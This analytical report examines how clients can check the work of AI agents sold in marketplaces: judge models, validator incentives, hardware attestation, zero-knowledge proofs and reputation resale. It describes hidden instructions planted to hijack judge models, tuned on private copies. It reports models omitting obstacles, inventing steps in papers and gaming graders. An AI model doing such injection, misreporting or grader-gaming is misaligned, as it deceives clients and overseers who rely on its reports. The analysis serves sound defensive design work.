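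*VeriLLM* (2025) proposes that validators commit to the results of their calculation before they learn which parts they will have to reveal. A validator that skipped the calculation would then have nothing valid to show. This works for reruns, but not for opinions about something like a translation, where there is no such calculation to reveal. Validators could keep their scores secret until everyone has voted, but they might all guess 100 because most translations are good. Planting translations with known errors would expose validators that guess this way.

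In Ethereum's Validation Registry, the agent's side picks both the validator and the jobs to be checked. Checking 5 percent of jobs therefore doesn't deter cheating, because even if the validator is honest, the operator can use an expensive model for those jobs and a cheap one for the rest. Someone else has to choose both the job and the validator, preferably after delivery. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a network where validators rerun part of the work of randomly assigned participants.

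Random assignment is less useful if some validators collude with the operator. If these validators make up 30 percent of a large pool, they will hold a majority on 22 percent of three-member panels and 5 percent of 15-member panels. The larger panel costs five times as much, and the operator can still improve its chances by registering more validators, unless each one needs a substantial deposit or a verified identity.

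## Can a language model judge the work reliably?

A rerun can confirm that the translator used the promised model, and a spot-check task can expose errors in a passage with a known answer. Neither check shows whether the rest of the manual is translated well. A sentence has many correct translations, so a program can't grade the manual by comparing it with a single reference translation. A bilingual engineer could judge it, but would probably charge more than the translator's $30. Registries and escrow schemes therefore use judge models, which are language models that grade another agent's work.

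Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose a network that breaks an agent's reasoning into small steps and sends each step to one of three kinds of validator:

| Validator | Typical work | Cost per check | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Arithmetic, code, file formats | $0.001 to $0.01 | 0% |
| Judge model | Ordinary reasoning | $0.01 to $0.10 | About 5% |
| Human expert | Ambiguous or high-stakes questions | $1 to $10 | About 30% |

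At these prices, checking each page of the 40-page manual once would cost $0.40 to $4 with a judge model and $40 to $400 with a human. Huang and colleagues attribute the high human error rate to variability and fatigue, but people also get the hardest questions in this design.

### Three ways to set up a judge

In the simplest arrangement, one model judges the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of AI-made visual designs, has its judge score each design on five dimensions. A rubric for the translator might cover accuracy, terminology and missing text.

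In TRUST, a panel of validators votes on each step. A lottery picks the validators, with better odds for those with larger deposits. Each validator first submits a scrambled version of its vote and reveals the vote only after the deadline, so validators can't copy each other. A step passes if validators with about two-thirds of the panel's deposits vote for it.

A judge can also use tools to test the work. TRUST recalculates the intermediate values in mathematical work and runs any available tests on code. ClawHub's judge model also uses scanner results. For the manual, a program could extract every voltage from the Korean and Portuguese versions and list the differences. This would cost almost nothing and would catch a wrong voltage, the error that worries the manufacturer most, but it would miss a sentence that confuses the live wire with the earth wire.

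### How often do judges agree with experts?

How often scientists agree with a language model's verdicts depends heavily on what it is judging. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on a Carnegie Mellon study in which nine AI models worked on 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra judged the resulting 135 papers, checking each one four times against strict criteria. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

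*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement where no one can look up the answer. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written research proposals out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured that researcher's preferred proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, favoured it 60 percent of the time, and the other 18 models were within the margin of error of guessing.

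General ability was a poor guide to success on this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general agent tests, but they scored near chance here. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way and the exact ranking is unreliable.

The task was also hard for people. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A registry that collects a single score on work like this would get a weak signal from a hurried expert as well as from a model.

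Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, choosing the experts' favourite 69 percent of the time. This implies that it did so only about a quarter of the time on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. This bias would do less harm in a marketplace, where following the client's brief is part of the job, but it could lead a judge to prefer a translator that repeats the brief back.

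### Preferences that have nothing to do with quality

Huang and colleagues note that judge models are known to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes much of this effect but requires twice as many judgments.

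The other two biases, towards length and towards the judge's own style, are harder to remove. The translator's operator can exploit a bias towards length by adding pages of confident notes about terminology. In the Carnegie Mellon study, GPT-6 Astra was both a judge and a competitor, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers in which it found no breach of scientific integrity. It may have been the best researcher, but a bias towards its own style could have produced the same ranking. A second judge from another company would help to settle the question.

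A submission can also contain text addressed to the judge, perhaps where a human reader would never see it. The security company Gray Swan measured how often hidden instructions take control of AI agents in general. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for an open Nvidia model. Open models did worse overall, which is a problem for validators who want a cheap judge they can run themselves. The rates might differ for a judge that only reads and scores. Still, an operator who knows which model is judging can test hidden instructions on a private copy and submit only those that work.

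A report that looks honest can mislead a judge even if it contains no hidden text. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In the Carnegie Mellon study, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check, mostly because they described steps that the models had never taken. Some also gave figures that contradicted the models' logs. A judge should therefore see the work itself and, where possible, a log that the agent could not edit.

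### Why copies of one judge make the same mistakes

Suppose five judges each give a wrong verdict 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is wrong only if at least three err on the same job, which happens about 0.1 percent of the time. If the five judges are copies of one model that always err together, the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the client pays for four extra judges without any gain in accuracy.

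Copies of a model have the same training, so they have the same blind spots. If the model has learned a wrong Portuguese term for a type of circuit breaker, every copy will tend to accept it. Random variation between runs can change close decisions but won't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. The problem is worse if the translator uses the same model, because whatever led the translator to make a mistake will also make the judges likely to accept it. A hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

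The safety calculations in TRUST assume that errors are independent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that several models may make similar mistakes, and suggest using validators from different model families. This should help, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A registry could measure how much its judges' mistakes overlap by giving them all the same work with known errors and counting how often they miss the same ones.

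### When agreeing pays better than telling the truth

TRUST pays a validator a reward R if its vote agrees with the panel's verdict. If it disagrees, it loses a penalty P with probability s, and otherwise gets nothing. The probability s depends on its reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1:

s = s_min + (s_max − s_min)(1 − r)

After each vote, a validator's new reputation is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the validator agreed with the panel. The paper calls votes that agree with the panel "correct", but the formula doesn't measure whether they are accurate.

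In the paper's worked example, R is 6, P is 8 and s is at most 0.5, so a dissenting validator with the lowest reputation loses 4 on average. Suppose such a validator finds a wrong voltage in the manual:

| Its vote | If the panel passes the manual | If the panel rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Gains 6 | Loses 4 on average |
| Fail | Loses 4 on average | Gains 6 |

Let p be the chance that the panel passes the manual, and suppose that one vote is too small to change the result. The expected payoffs are:

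Pass: pR − (1 − p)sP

Fail: (1 − p)R − psP

The average payoff from voting to pass minus the average payoff from voting to fail is (2p − 1)(R + sP), which is positive whenever p is above one half. The validator then earns more on average by approving a manual it knows to be dangerous. If p is 80 percent, voting to pass earns 4 on average and voting to fail loses 2. Raising the reward or the penalty strengthens this incentive, because both increase R + sP.

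One vote can matter on a small panel. If five validators have equal deposits, a manual needs four votes to pass, so the careful validator needs only one ally to block it. The false vote then pays better only if each of the other four is more than about 73 percent likely to approve the manual. Validators who don't read Portuguese could easily be that likely to approve it.

Reviewers can also earn more by guessing than by checking the work. According to the paper's figures, an honest human who errs 30 percent of the time earns 3 per check. If panels pass 95 percent of all work, someone who approves everything unread earns 5.5. Secret voting doesn't prevent this guessing.

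Huang and colleagues prove that honest validators profit and malicious ones lose money, but they assume that the panel's verdict is correct and that malicious validators always vote against it. They also state the payment rule only for human validators and assume that judge models are never malicious. If a registry used the same rule for judge models, the models' owners would have a reason to tune them to vote with the expected majority.

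### Agents that learn to please the judge

A judge that works well at first can become less reliable as agents adapt to it. Suppose the translator's operator tries 100 versions of its instructions and keeps the one with the highest score. That version probably translates well, but it probably also benefits from the judge's errors. If quality and error vary equally across the versions and follow bell curves, each accounts on average for half of the winner's lead. Repeating the search every week adds small gains from both. Once the underlying model can't translate any better, the score can rise further only by exploiting the judge's errors.

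This can happen without anyone intending it. The operator may sincerely believe that the translations are improving because the scores are rising. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, sellers likewise rewrote their descriptions to win over AI buyers without changing the tools.

Some models also reason about how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where this appears in a model's written reasoning, which it calls "verbalized metagaming". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, even when it is not what the user wanted. That is one user's impression, but a registry that ranks agents by judge scores would reward this skill.

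A registry can detect agents tailoring their work to its main judge by adding a second judge, from another model family, whose scores never affect ranking or pay. If the main judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's stay flat, the agents are probably learning what the main judge scores highly. Operators shouldn't see the second judge's scores, or they will start to optimise for those too.

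### Appeals, audits and later results

TRUST lets human experts decide appeals. This mainly helps honest agents whose work a judge has wrongly rejected, because they know about the mistake and have a reason to appeal. An appeal is unlikely when a judge wrongly approves a translated manual, because the translator is satisfied with the result and the manufacturer can't read the translation.

Human panels can be unreliable too. Huang and colleagues consider a panel of five experts, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of being malicious and otherwise errs 30 percent of the time. They state that the panel passes about 85 percent of sound work, but their formula gives 39 percent, because each member votes correctly only 63 percent of the time and at least four of the five must do so. The panel would also pass about 7 percent of bad work. A marketplace might do better with one well-paid specialist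 who has time to check the work thoroughly.

Random human audits can catch problems that no one has noticed. At 40 dollars per manual, the bottom of the human price range, auditing 5 percent of manuals would add an average of 2 dollars to each job. The results also measure how reliable the judge's approvals are. If experts find no serious error in 60 randomly chosen manuals that the judge approved, the marketplace can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of approved manuals contain one.

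Audits can also correct the validators' incentives, but only if the marketplace changes what it pays for. Suppose the validator who found the wrong voltage is sure the panel will pass the manual. If experts audited 5 percent of jobs and the marketplace kept rewarding agreement on the rest, the penalty for an audited mistake would have to exceed 184 before an honest vote paid better. It is simpler to stop rewarding agreement, pay a flat fee for each check, and add rewards and penalties only when an expert has audited the job.

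Later events sometimes show how good the work was. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores AI models on the measured results of the experiments they design, so no judge has to rate the plan. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human experts with less than half the computing. Work with a measurable result is therefore a good candidate for delayed ratings, which would let a marketplace correct the records of both the agent and the judge.

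The result still has to measure the right thing. *TastyBench* found that models did badly at predicting how quickly research papers would gather citations, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of a paper's value. The manufacturer could count calls from Portuguese-speaking customers about wiring faults, but no calls after six months could mean either that the manual is correct or that nobody has yet needed the page with the wrong voltage.

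## What do secure hardware and cryptographic proofs add to a track record?

A judge model can only give an opinion on the translated manual. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof lets the operator show which program or model produced the text. This is a narrower claim, but the client can check it without rerunning the job, and the operator can keep its prompts secret.

### One attestation from start to finish

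A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In most designs the processor also encrypts the area's memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has one for GPUs.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used Amazon's version to prove that a public safety filter had checked an OpenClaw agent's responses. The translator could use a similar procedure to prove that a published program had compared the voltages in the Korean and Portuguese texts:

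1. The operator publishes the program's source code. Anyone can build the program and calculate its measurement, a digital fingerprint of the finished file.
2. The operator loads the program into the TEE, which takes its own measurement. The operator then adds its prompts, which stay secret and unmeasured.
3. The purchasing agent sends the manual and a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reply with an old report.
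4. The program returns the translation and calculates one fingerprint of the manual, the random number and the translation. The TEE signs this fingerprint and the measurement with a key that the operator can't read.
5. The purchasing agent checks that the signature traces back to the TEE's maker, that the measurement matches the published program, and that the fingerprint matches the files.

In the experiment, producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Running inside the TEE made responses 25 to 38 percent slower, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. The researchers tampered with the filter, the report or the response in 210 trials, and verification caught every change.

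The safety filter itself was much less reliable, catching only 54 percent of unsafe responses. Its code is public, so a dishonest operator can also practise getting past it. Jin, Duan and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. The report also didn't cover the language model, which ran on an outside company's computers.

Some proposals call much weaker checks "attestation". In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor compares the agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions before each run. This can catch an unapproved change, but the monitor doesn't sign its results, so a client at another company has to trust the operator to report them accurately.

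### When the operator holds the machine

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware behind it. In an attack disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then sign reports for any program on any computer, without using a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from someone else's computer, and extracted other secret keys from a protected AMD machine.

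*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrates a similar attack using a $159 device that makes a server read old data as if it were current. On Intel hardware, the researchers' modified program received a valid report describing a trusted program. Other attacks need no device. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes how someone who controls an AMD server's software can forge valid reports.

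Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix. Both companies gave much the same answer about the $159 device, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. AMD has since announced chips with tamper sensors, but TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* says they are for uses such as defence and industrial equipment, with samples due in the second half of 2027.

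The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre. It is little help to the manufacturer if the translator's operator keeps the server at home, because the report is supposed to prevent cheating by the same person who has physical access to the server. An operator hoping to steal a 5,000-dollar advance could easily afford the equipment.

An ordinary Intel report doesn't show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that a report from a Google data centre looks the same as one from a basement. Amazon's and Microsoft's reports do identify the cloud company. Intel has designed a way for any data centre to sign for its own machines, but had not released the tools when the post appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud sends people to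 inspect machines in person.

After the 2025 attacks, every network that published a response either already vetted its operators or started to. So in practice, an open marketplace that relies on secure hardware also has to trust a cloud company or whoever decides which operators to admit. The purchasing agent is still better off, because an operator who rents a server from Amazon can't attach anything to the server's memory, and Amazon has little reason to help someone cheat on a 30-dollar translation.

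A client can also check a genuine machine but end up connected to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) says that researchers tested seven ways of tying a machine's signed report to a connection, and none prevented this. The second machine could read the manual, but it couldn't put a false translation into the first machine's signed report.

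### Proving which model produced the text

A zero-knowledge proof of inference works without secure hardware. The operator publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After running the model, the operator calculates a proof that a model with those weights produced the output. In *NanoZK* (2026), the operator proves each layer of the model separately and uses fingerprints to show that each layer started from the previous layer's result. The client sees the commitment, the output and the proofs, but not the weights or the input.

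The manufacturer would need the proof to cover the fingerprint of its own manual as well. Otherwise, the proof would show only that the model produces this Portuguese text from some input.

These proofs are quick to check but slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over 1 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, each for a single pass over 512 tokens. The system is meant to prove how a model was trained, which requires proving the same kind of pass. Ordinary processors are much slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), 32 processor threads took 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a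 model from 2019.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens with zkLLM would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but one pass over a finished text can check all its tokens. If each 512-token section held half a page of Korean and its translation, the safety manual would need about 80 proofs. At *zkLLMPoT*'s speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, these would take nearly three hours. That might be acceptable for the manual, but leading models are probably far larger, and only the owner of a closed model could make the proofs.

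Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to the whole calculation in 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the model. The client can check these in 12 milliseconds, but it also sees the weights on that path, and an error elsewhere could go unnoticed.

### Proving what a website sent

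The translator may also need to prove that Maria's Glossary returned "live wire". A saved copy of the web page isn't enough, because the translator could have edited it. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, doesn't help either, because both sides hold the same session keys, so either could have written the message.

zkTLS, also called a web proof, adds a third party called a notary. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe how it works:

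1. The translator and the notary set up the connection to Glossary together, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. Glossary replies as usual and needs no new software. Only the translator can read the reply.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The translator shows the purchasing agent the relevant part and hides the rest, such as its password. The purchasing agent checks this part against the notary's signature.

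The same method works for closed models, because the notary can confirm that a reply came from Anthropic's server. In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary request took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, the first request took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6, because each request carried the whole conversation so far. Sending requests through a TEE took 2 seconds, but the client has to trust the TEE to keep the contents private.

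A notary that colludes with the translator's operator or loses its signing key can allow false proofs, so the purchasing agent should accept only notaries the operator doesn't control.

A web proof also doesn't show what the agent did with the data. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a single proof that a server sent the data and that a given program used the data to calculate the result.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the client has to trust |
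|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | This program returned this output | The hardware maker and whoever holds the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this output | The cryptography |
| Web proof | This server sent this reply | The notary |

### Perfect proofs of worthless jobs

An operator could build a track record by saving one of these proofs for every job. Each entry would show which program did the work, so a client could ignore entries from before the program last changed. Ratings don't usually include this information.

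Few agents have anything close to such a record. Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, a demonstration agent that attaches a proof to each trading decision. It uses a TEE to fetch public prices, and it uses web proofs for Claude's replies. In their December 2025 survey, ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for blockchain agents, had only experimental support for secure hardware. 0G, which has several machines agree on a model's output, was at an early stage. Olas could also have several operators confirm a result, but its agents rarely used this feature.

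ERC-8004 lets agents list hardware attestation as a reason to trust them, but checking attestation reports in a smart contract is expensive. According to the Ritual developer's post, checking an Intel report uses 4 to 5 million units of gas, and checking one from Amazon uses about 63 million. A developer in the Ethereum forum discussion recommended checking reports in batches off the blockchain. The registry would then store only the checking service's result, but clients could repeat the check if the reports were public.

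Even perfect proofs can be worthless if an agent's operator is also its client. Suppose the translator's operator runs honest, attested code on an Amazon server, opens 20 client wallets and sends itself 212 sentences such as "The shop is closed on Sunday". Every translation is correct and every signature is valid. At the speeds Jin, Duan and colleagues measured, this history would take about 12 minutes and cost 4 cents in server time, plus the model's fees.

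The log would contain no false entries, but a client would learn nothing from it about real demand or harder work, as with the fake escrow jobs described earlier.

The operator could also give the program a glossary full of wrong terms. The proof would then correctly show that the advertised program had used that glossary.

### Leaving out the failures

Suppose the translator does 300 real jobs and 88 go badly, but the operator publishes proofs of only the 212 good ones. Under the Beta formula, the translator's score is 213/214, or more than 0.99, whereas the full record would give 213/302, or 0.71. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent this, and that an operator could also reuse old proofs.

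ERC-8004's Validation Registry has the same weakness. In Ethereum's October 2025 draft, the agent's owner or a delegate files each validation request with a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs, so the operator can look at the finished translation before deciding whether to have it checked.

To make omissions easier to spot, the attested program numbers each job in order and adds a fingerprint of the previous entry, so removing job 147 leaves a visible gap. But the operator can still delete the latest entries. The operator could also restart the program from a copy saved before job 147, do a different job under that number and publish only the better result. Recording the latest number on a public blockchain would prevent both, because the operator can't restore an earlier version of the blockchain.

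The program also has to assign the number before the work starts, or the operator could hide a job that was going badly by switching off the machine. When the translator accepts the job, it should publish a signed entry with a fingerprint of the terms and a deadline. The registry would count the job as a failure if no result arrived in time. The purchasing agent should wait for this entry before sending the manual, or the translator could leave risky jobs out of the log.

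Escrow under ERC-8183 already provides part of this, because the blockchain shows the client's payment before the work is finished and a refund if the work fails. Each entry on Base costs a quarter of a cent, so recording the start and end of a job costs half a cent. That is trivial for a 30-dollar manual but half the price of a one-cent request.

Even a complete log can mislead if the operator has many agents. Suppose an operator starts 1,024 trading agents that each guess at random whether a price will rise or fall. After ten guesses, on average one agent will have been right every time. The operator can shut down the other 1,023 and advertise the survivor, whose log has no gaps and shows that it made every guess in advance. A client could discover this only if the registry linked all 1,024 agents to the same operator.

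## What happens to a reputation when the agent is sold?

Even a complete log of the translator's work describes only the operator who did that work. In ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell or give away. The standard's August 2025 draft mentioned such transfers only as a possible future direction. The October draft made the tokens transferable and listed Ethereum marketplaces for transferring agents among its intended uses.

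Suppose the translator's operator sells token 48,213 to a stranger. The 212 ratings stay with the token, and the average is still 97. The registry clears only the payment address when the token is transferred. It doesn't check whether the buyer has kept the same model and instructions, and the output of the function that returns the average doesn't show that the owner has changed.

There can be good reasons for such a sale. If the buyer takes over the whole business, including its glossaries and methods, the old ratings may still be a fair guide. But a buyer can discard them and use the ratings to collect advances for manuals it will never deliver.

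### Most known transfers look like handovers to users

Some tokens are transferred even though the agent isn't sold. Brickken's *Prepare ERC-8004 identity ownership transfer* explains that, by default, the platform owns the identities it registers for users, but a user can later ask Brickken to move the token to their own wallet. The same person may run the agent before and after the transfer.

Xiong and colleagues followed the tokens of the 50 accounts that had received the most new agents on each of three blockchains. One account, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 tokens and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. Execution Market's account passed on 125 of its 194 tokens to 40 addresses. Nookplot is unlikely to have found 6,909 separate buyers for established agents, so it was probably distributing new identities to its users.

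A rule that wiped an agent's record at every transfer would therefore affect many people who had not bought their agents. The rule would do no harm if the platform handed over the token before the agent's first rating. But a Brickken user who took over the token after the agent had done a year of good work would lose the whole record.

None of the transfers Xiong and colleagues describe is a sale of an agent for its reputation. Antoine (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent?*, describes a hypothetical $50,000 offer from a competitor for an agent with 2,400 completed jobs. RNWY, a company building a system of non-transferable identities, warns of "reputation laundering" through such sales in *Can AI Agents Fake Identity?* (2026) but names no case. Identity resale is therefore a plausible attack, but these sources document no example of it. A private sale would also be hard to recognise,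 because the ledger can show that a token moved but not why.

Agents' reputations have little resale value so far, because most agents have no ratings and a high average rating is easy to fake. Resale will become more attractive if clients start to rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

### Who buys a good name?

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market where a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past performance. Some owners are better at the work than others, and customers can't see when a name is sold. Tadelis shows that people will always trade names in such a market, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy names with good reputations.

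Hakenes and Peitz (2006) explain in *Observable Reputation Trading* that bad new owners have a strong interest in buying a reputation because, unlike good ones, they can't build one themselves.

An incompetent buyer is more likely to outbid a competent one for a good record when clients are slow to discover mistakes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that clients pay 30 dollars per manual to a translator with a good record and 10 dollars to one without. A competent newcomer needs 50 jobs to earn a good record, so buying one is worth 50 × 20 = 1,000 dollars. An incompetent newcomer can never earn a good record, but can buy one and charge the higher price until clients discover the mistakes. If that takes 100 jobs, the record is worth 2,000 dollars to the incompetent newcomer, who will outbid the competent one. If it takes only 20 jobs, the record is worth 400 dollars to the incompetent newcomer,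 and the competent one will outbid them.

The worse buyer gets the agent when mistakes take longer to discover than a good record takes to build. This is more likely for an agent that works on safety manuals than for one that works on share prices.

Hakenes and Peitz find the better outcome in a model based on German doctors' practices, where patients can see that the doctor has changed. Good new doctors outbid bad ones for practices with many privately insured patients, who bring in higher fees, because a bad doctor would soon lose those patients. According to a guidebook they cite, about 30 percent of privately insured patients actually leave after a change of owner. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) also finds that names can keep their value when everyone sees the sale, and that competent firms can distinguish themselves.

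Agent registries look more like Tadelis's market than the one Hakenes and Peitz model. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, a doctor's reputation exists only among that doctor's own patients, who know what the treatment was like before. A registry score also attracts strangers, who have nothing to compare the new owner's work with. The transfer is recorded on a public ledger, but a client who reads only the average score won't see it.

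The possibility of resale also affects operators who never sell. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) finds that high-quality owners are more likely to be able to sell their trademark when they retire, but may earn less from their reputation while they work. Hakenes and Peitz, however, cite models in which the right to sell gives owners a better incentive to work hard. An operator who plans to sell the translator next year has a reason to be careful with every manual until then, and a ban on sales would remove that reason.

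### Identities that can't be transferred

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would give each agent one identity across several blockchains. The identity number comes from the agent's account address, and the identity token can't move to another account. According to the proposal, a buyer would otherwise inherit trust they did not earn. The proposal acknowledges that this restriction rules out a resale market, but an owner could still name other people as operators in the agent's description.

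TAP leaves the underlying ERC-8004 tokens transferable, which seems to create a loophole. The translator's operator could disconnect the Base token from its TAP identity and sell it. The buyer could then connect the token to their own TAP identity and get credit for the 212 ratings, because TAP counts good ratings only while the connection is active. By TAP's published formula, those ratings are worth about 6,500 points on a scale from 0 to 10,000. Any penalties would stay with the seller. The proposal describes no rule that would close this loophole.

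Tying an identity to one key also causes trouble when an honest owner needs a new key. Hermes, an AI agent that posts for a project named Agentic Substrate, wrote on the Ethereum forum that under the project's current design, an agent that changes its key loses its reputation. The project is considering letting the old key sign a public statement that names the new one, after which the reputation would be frozen for a while.

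Hermes asked whether this would quietly let people transfer reputation again. It probably would, since a seller can name the buyer's key as easily as a spare key of their own. Clients would at least learn from the public statement that something had changed.

Antoine describes two other designs. Under the draft standard ERC-8170, a buyer gets a copy of the agent that starts with some of the original's memory but none of its ratings, and the seller keeps the original. The retiring operator could then sell a working translator without selling its reputation. Under ERC-8181, the agent's token belongs to an account that the token itself controls, so nobody can sell it. But the people who run the agent can still hand their permissions to someone else, which may have the same effect as a sale.

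### Discounting the old record

A registry could allow transfers but give less weight to ratings from before the latest transfer. Suppose the translator has a record of 206 good jobs and 6 bad ones. The Beta formula gives a score of 207/214, or 0.97. If, after the sale, the registry counts each old job as a tenth of a job, the score falls only slightly, to 21.6/23.2, or 0.93.

The difference appears once the new owner starts doing bad work. After ten bad jobs, the full record still gives 207/224, or 0.92, while the discounted one gives 21.6/33.2, or 0.65. With the discount, an honest buyer therefore keeps much of the benefit of the old record and clients can detect a bad buyer sooner, although the first few clients are still unprotected.

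A discount can also help an operator escape a bad record. An agent with 10 good jobs and 90 bad ones would normally score 31/122, or 0.25, after 20 more good jobs. If its operator first moved the token to a second wallet to trigger the discount, the same 20 jobs would raise the score to 22/32, or 0.69. To prevent this, the registry should discount only the good ratings and keep complaints at full weight. An honest buyer who doesn't want the complaints can register a new agent for a few cents.

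Showing clients the date of the last transfer is simpler and punishes nobody. The ledger already contains the dates of transfers and ratings, so a scoring service could report that 212 of the translator's ratings came before the transfer and three after it. The manufacturer's agent could then ask for a short test translation before sending the manual. It would also have to test an agent that had just moved from Brickken's wallet to its user's, unless the platform had publicly named that user before the first rating.

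### Letting control follow another token

*ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026), a draft, proposes almost the opposite of a non-transferable identity. It permanently ties an ERC-8004 agent to something else on the blockchain, usually another token, such as a character in a digital art collection. Whoever owns the character controls the agent. This suits projects whose customers expect to get the agent when they buy the character.

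If the translator's operator sold such a character, the buyer would get the translator and its ratings, but the owner listed in the ERC-8004 registry would stay the same. A service that discounted ratings after a transfer would miss the sale unless it also checked who owned the character.

The registry would not clear the payment address either, because the agent's own token does not move. Clients could keep paying the seller until the buyer changed the address, unless the contract linking the tokens had its own rule for this.

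A participant in the *Add ERC 8217* discussion noted that several agents can be tied to one character. Makeig's draft gives the character a single identifier that all of these agents share, so a scoring service could attach complaints to the character instead of to one agent. The owner could not then escape the complaints by registering another agent for the same character.

*Add ERC 8217* describes a project in which the agent's token sits in an account that belongs to the character, so selling the character also transfers the agent. A companion proposal, *ERC-8323*, lets clients check whether an agent's current holder still owns the original token. This would reveal a sale of one without the other, but not a sale of both together.

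### Selling the key or the company

A seller can avoid all of these rules by handing over the private key that controls the agent's account. The token stays in the same account, so the registry shows no transfer. The seller can also sell the company that owns the account.

The table compares how the designs handle these sales. The fourth row is for a registry that attaches each record to a verified person or company, as described earlier.

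| Design | Sale of the agent's token | Sale of the private key | Sale of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable token | Blocked | The record passes unnoticed | The record passes unnoticed |
| Wiping or discounting the record | The record loses some or all of its weight | No effect | No effect |
| Showing transfer dates | Clients can see the date | No warning | No warning |
| Binding to a person or company | The record stays with the seller | The record passes, but the seller remains answerable | The record passes with the company |
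| ERC-8217 | The other token moves instead, outside the registry | The record passes unnoticed | The record passes unnoticed |

Buying a key is riskier than buying a token because the seller may keep a copy. The seller could later empty the account or take the agent back, so a sensible buyer would pay less. But some accounts are programs with a list of authorised keys, and the seller can add the buyer's key and remove their own. The account's address doesn't change, so even a non-transferable identity stays attached to it. TAP supports such accounts. A client could find the change of keys in the account's history, but only if it knew to look there.

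An owner could also rent out the key. RNWY concedes that non-transferable identities don't prevent this, but argues that the owner still suffers if the renter ruins the agent's reputation. That would deter an owner who wanted to keep working, but not one about to retire.

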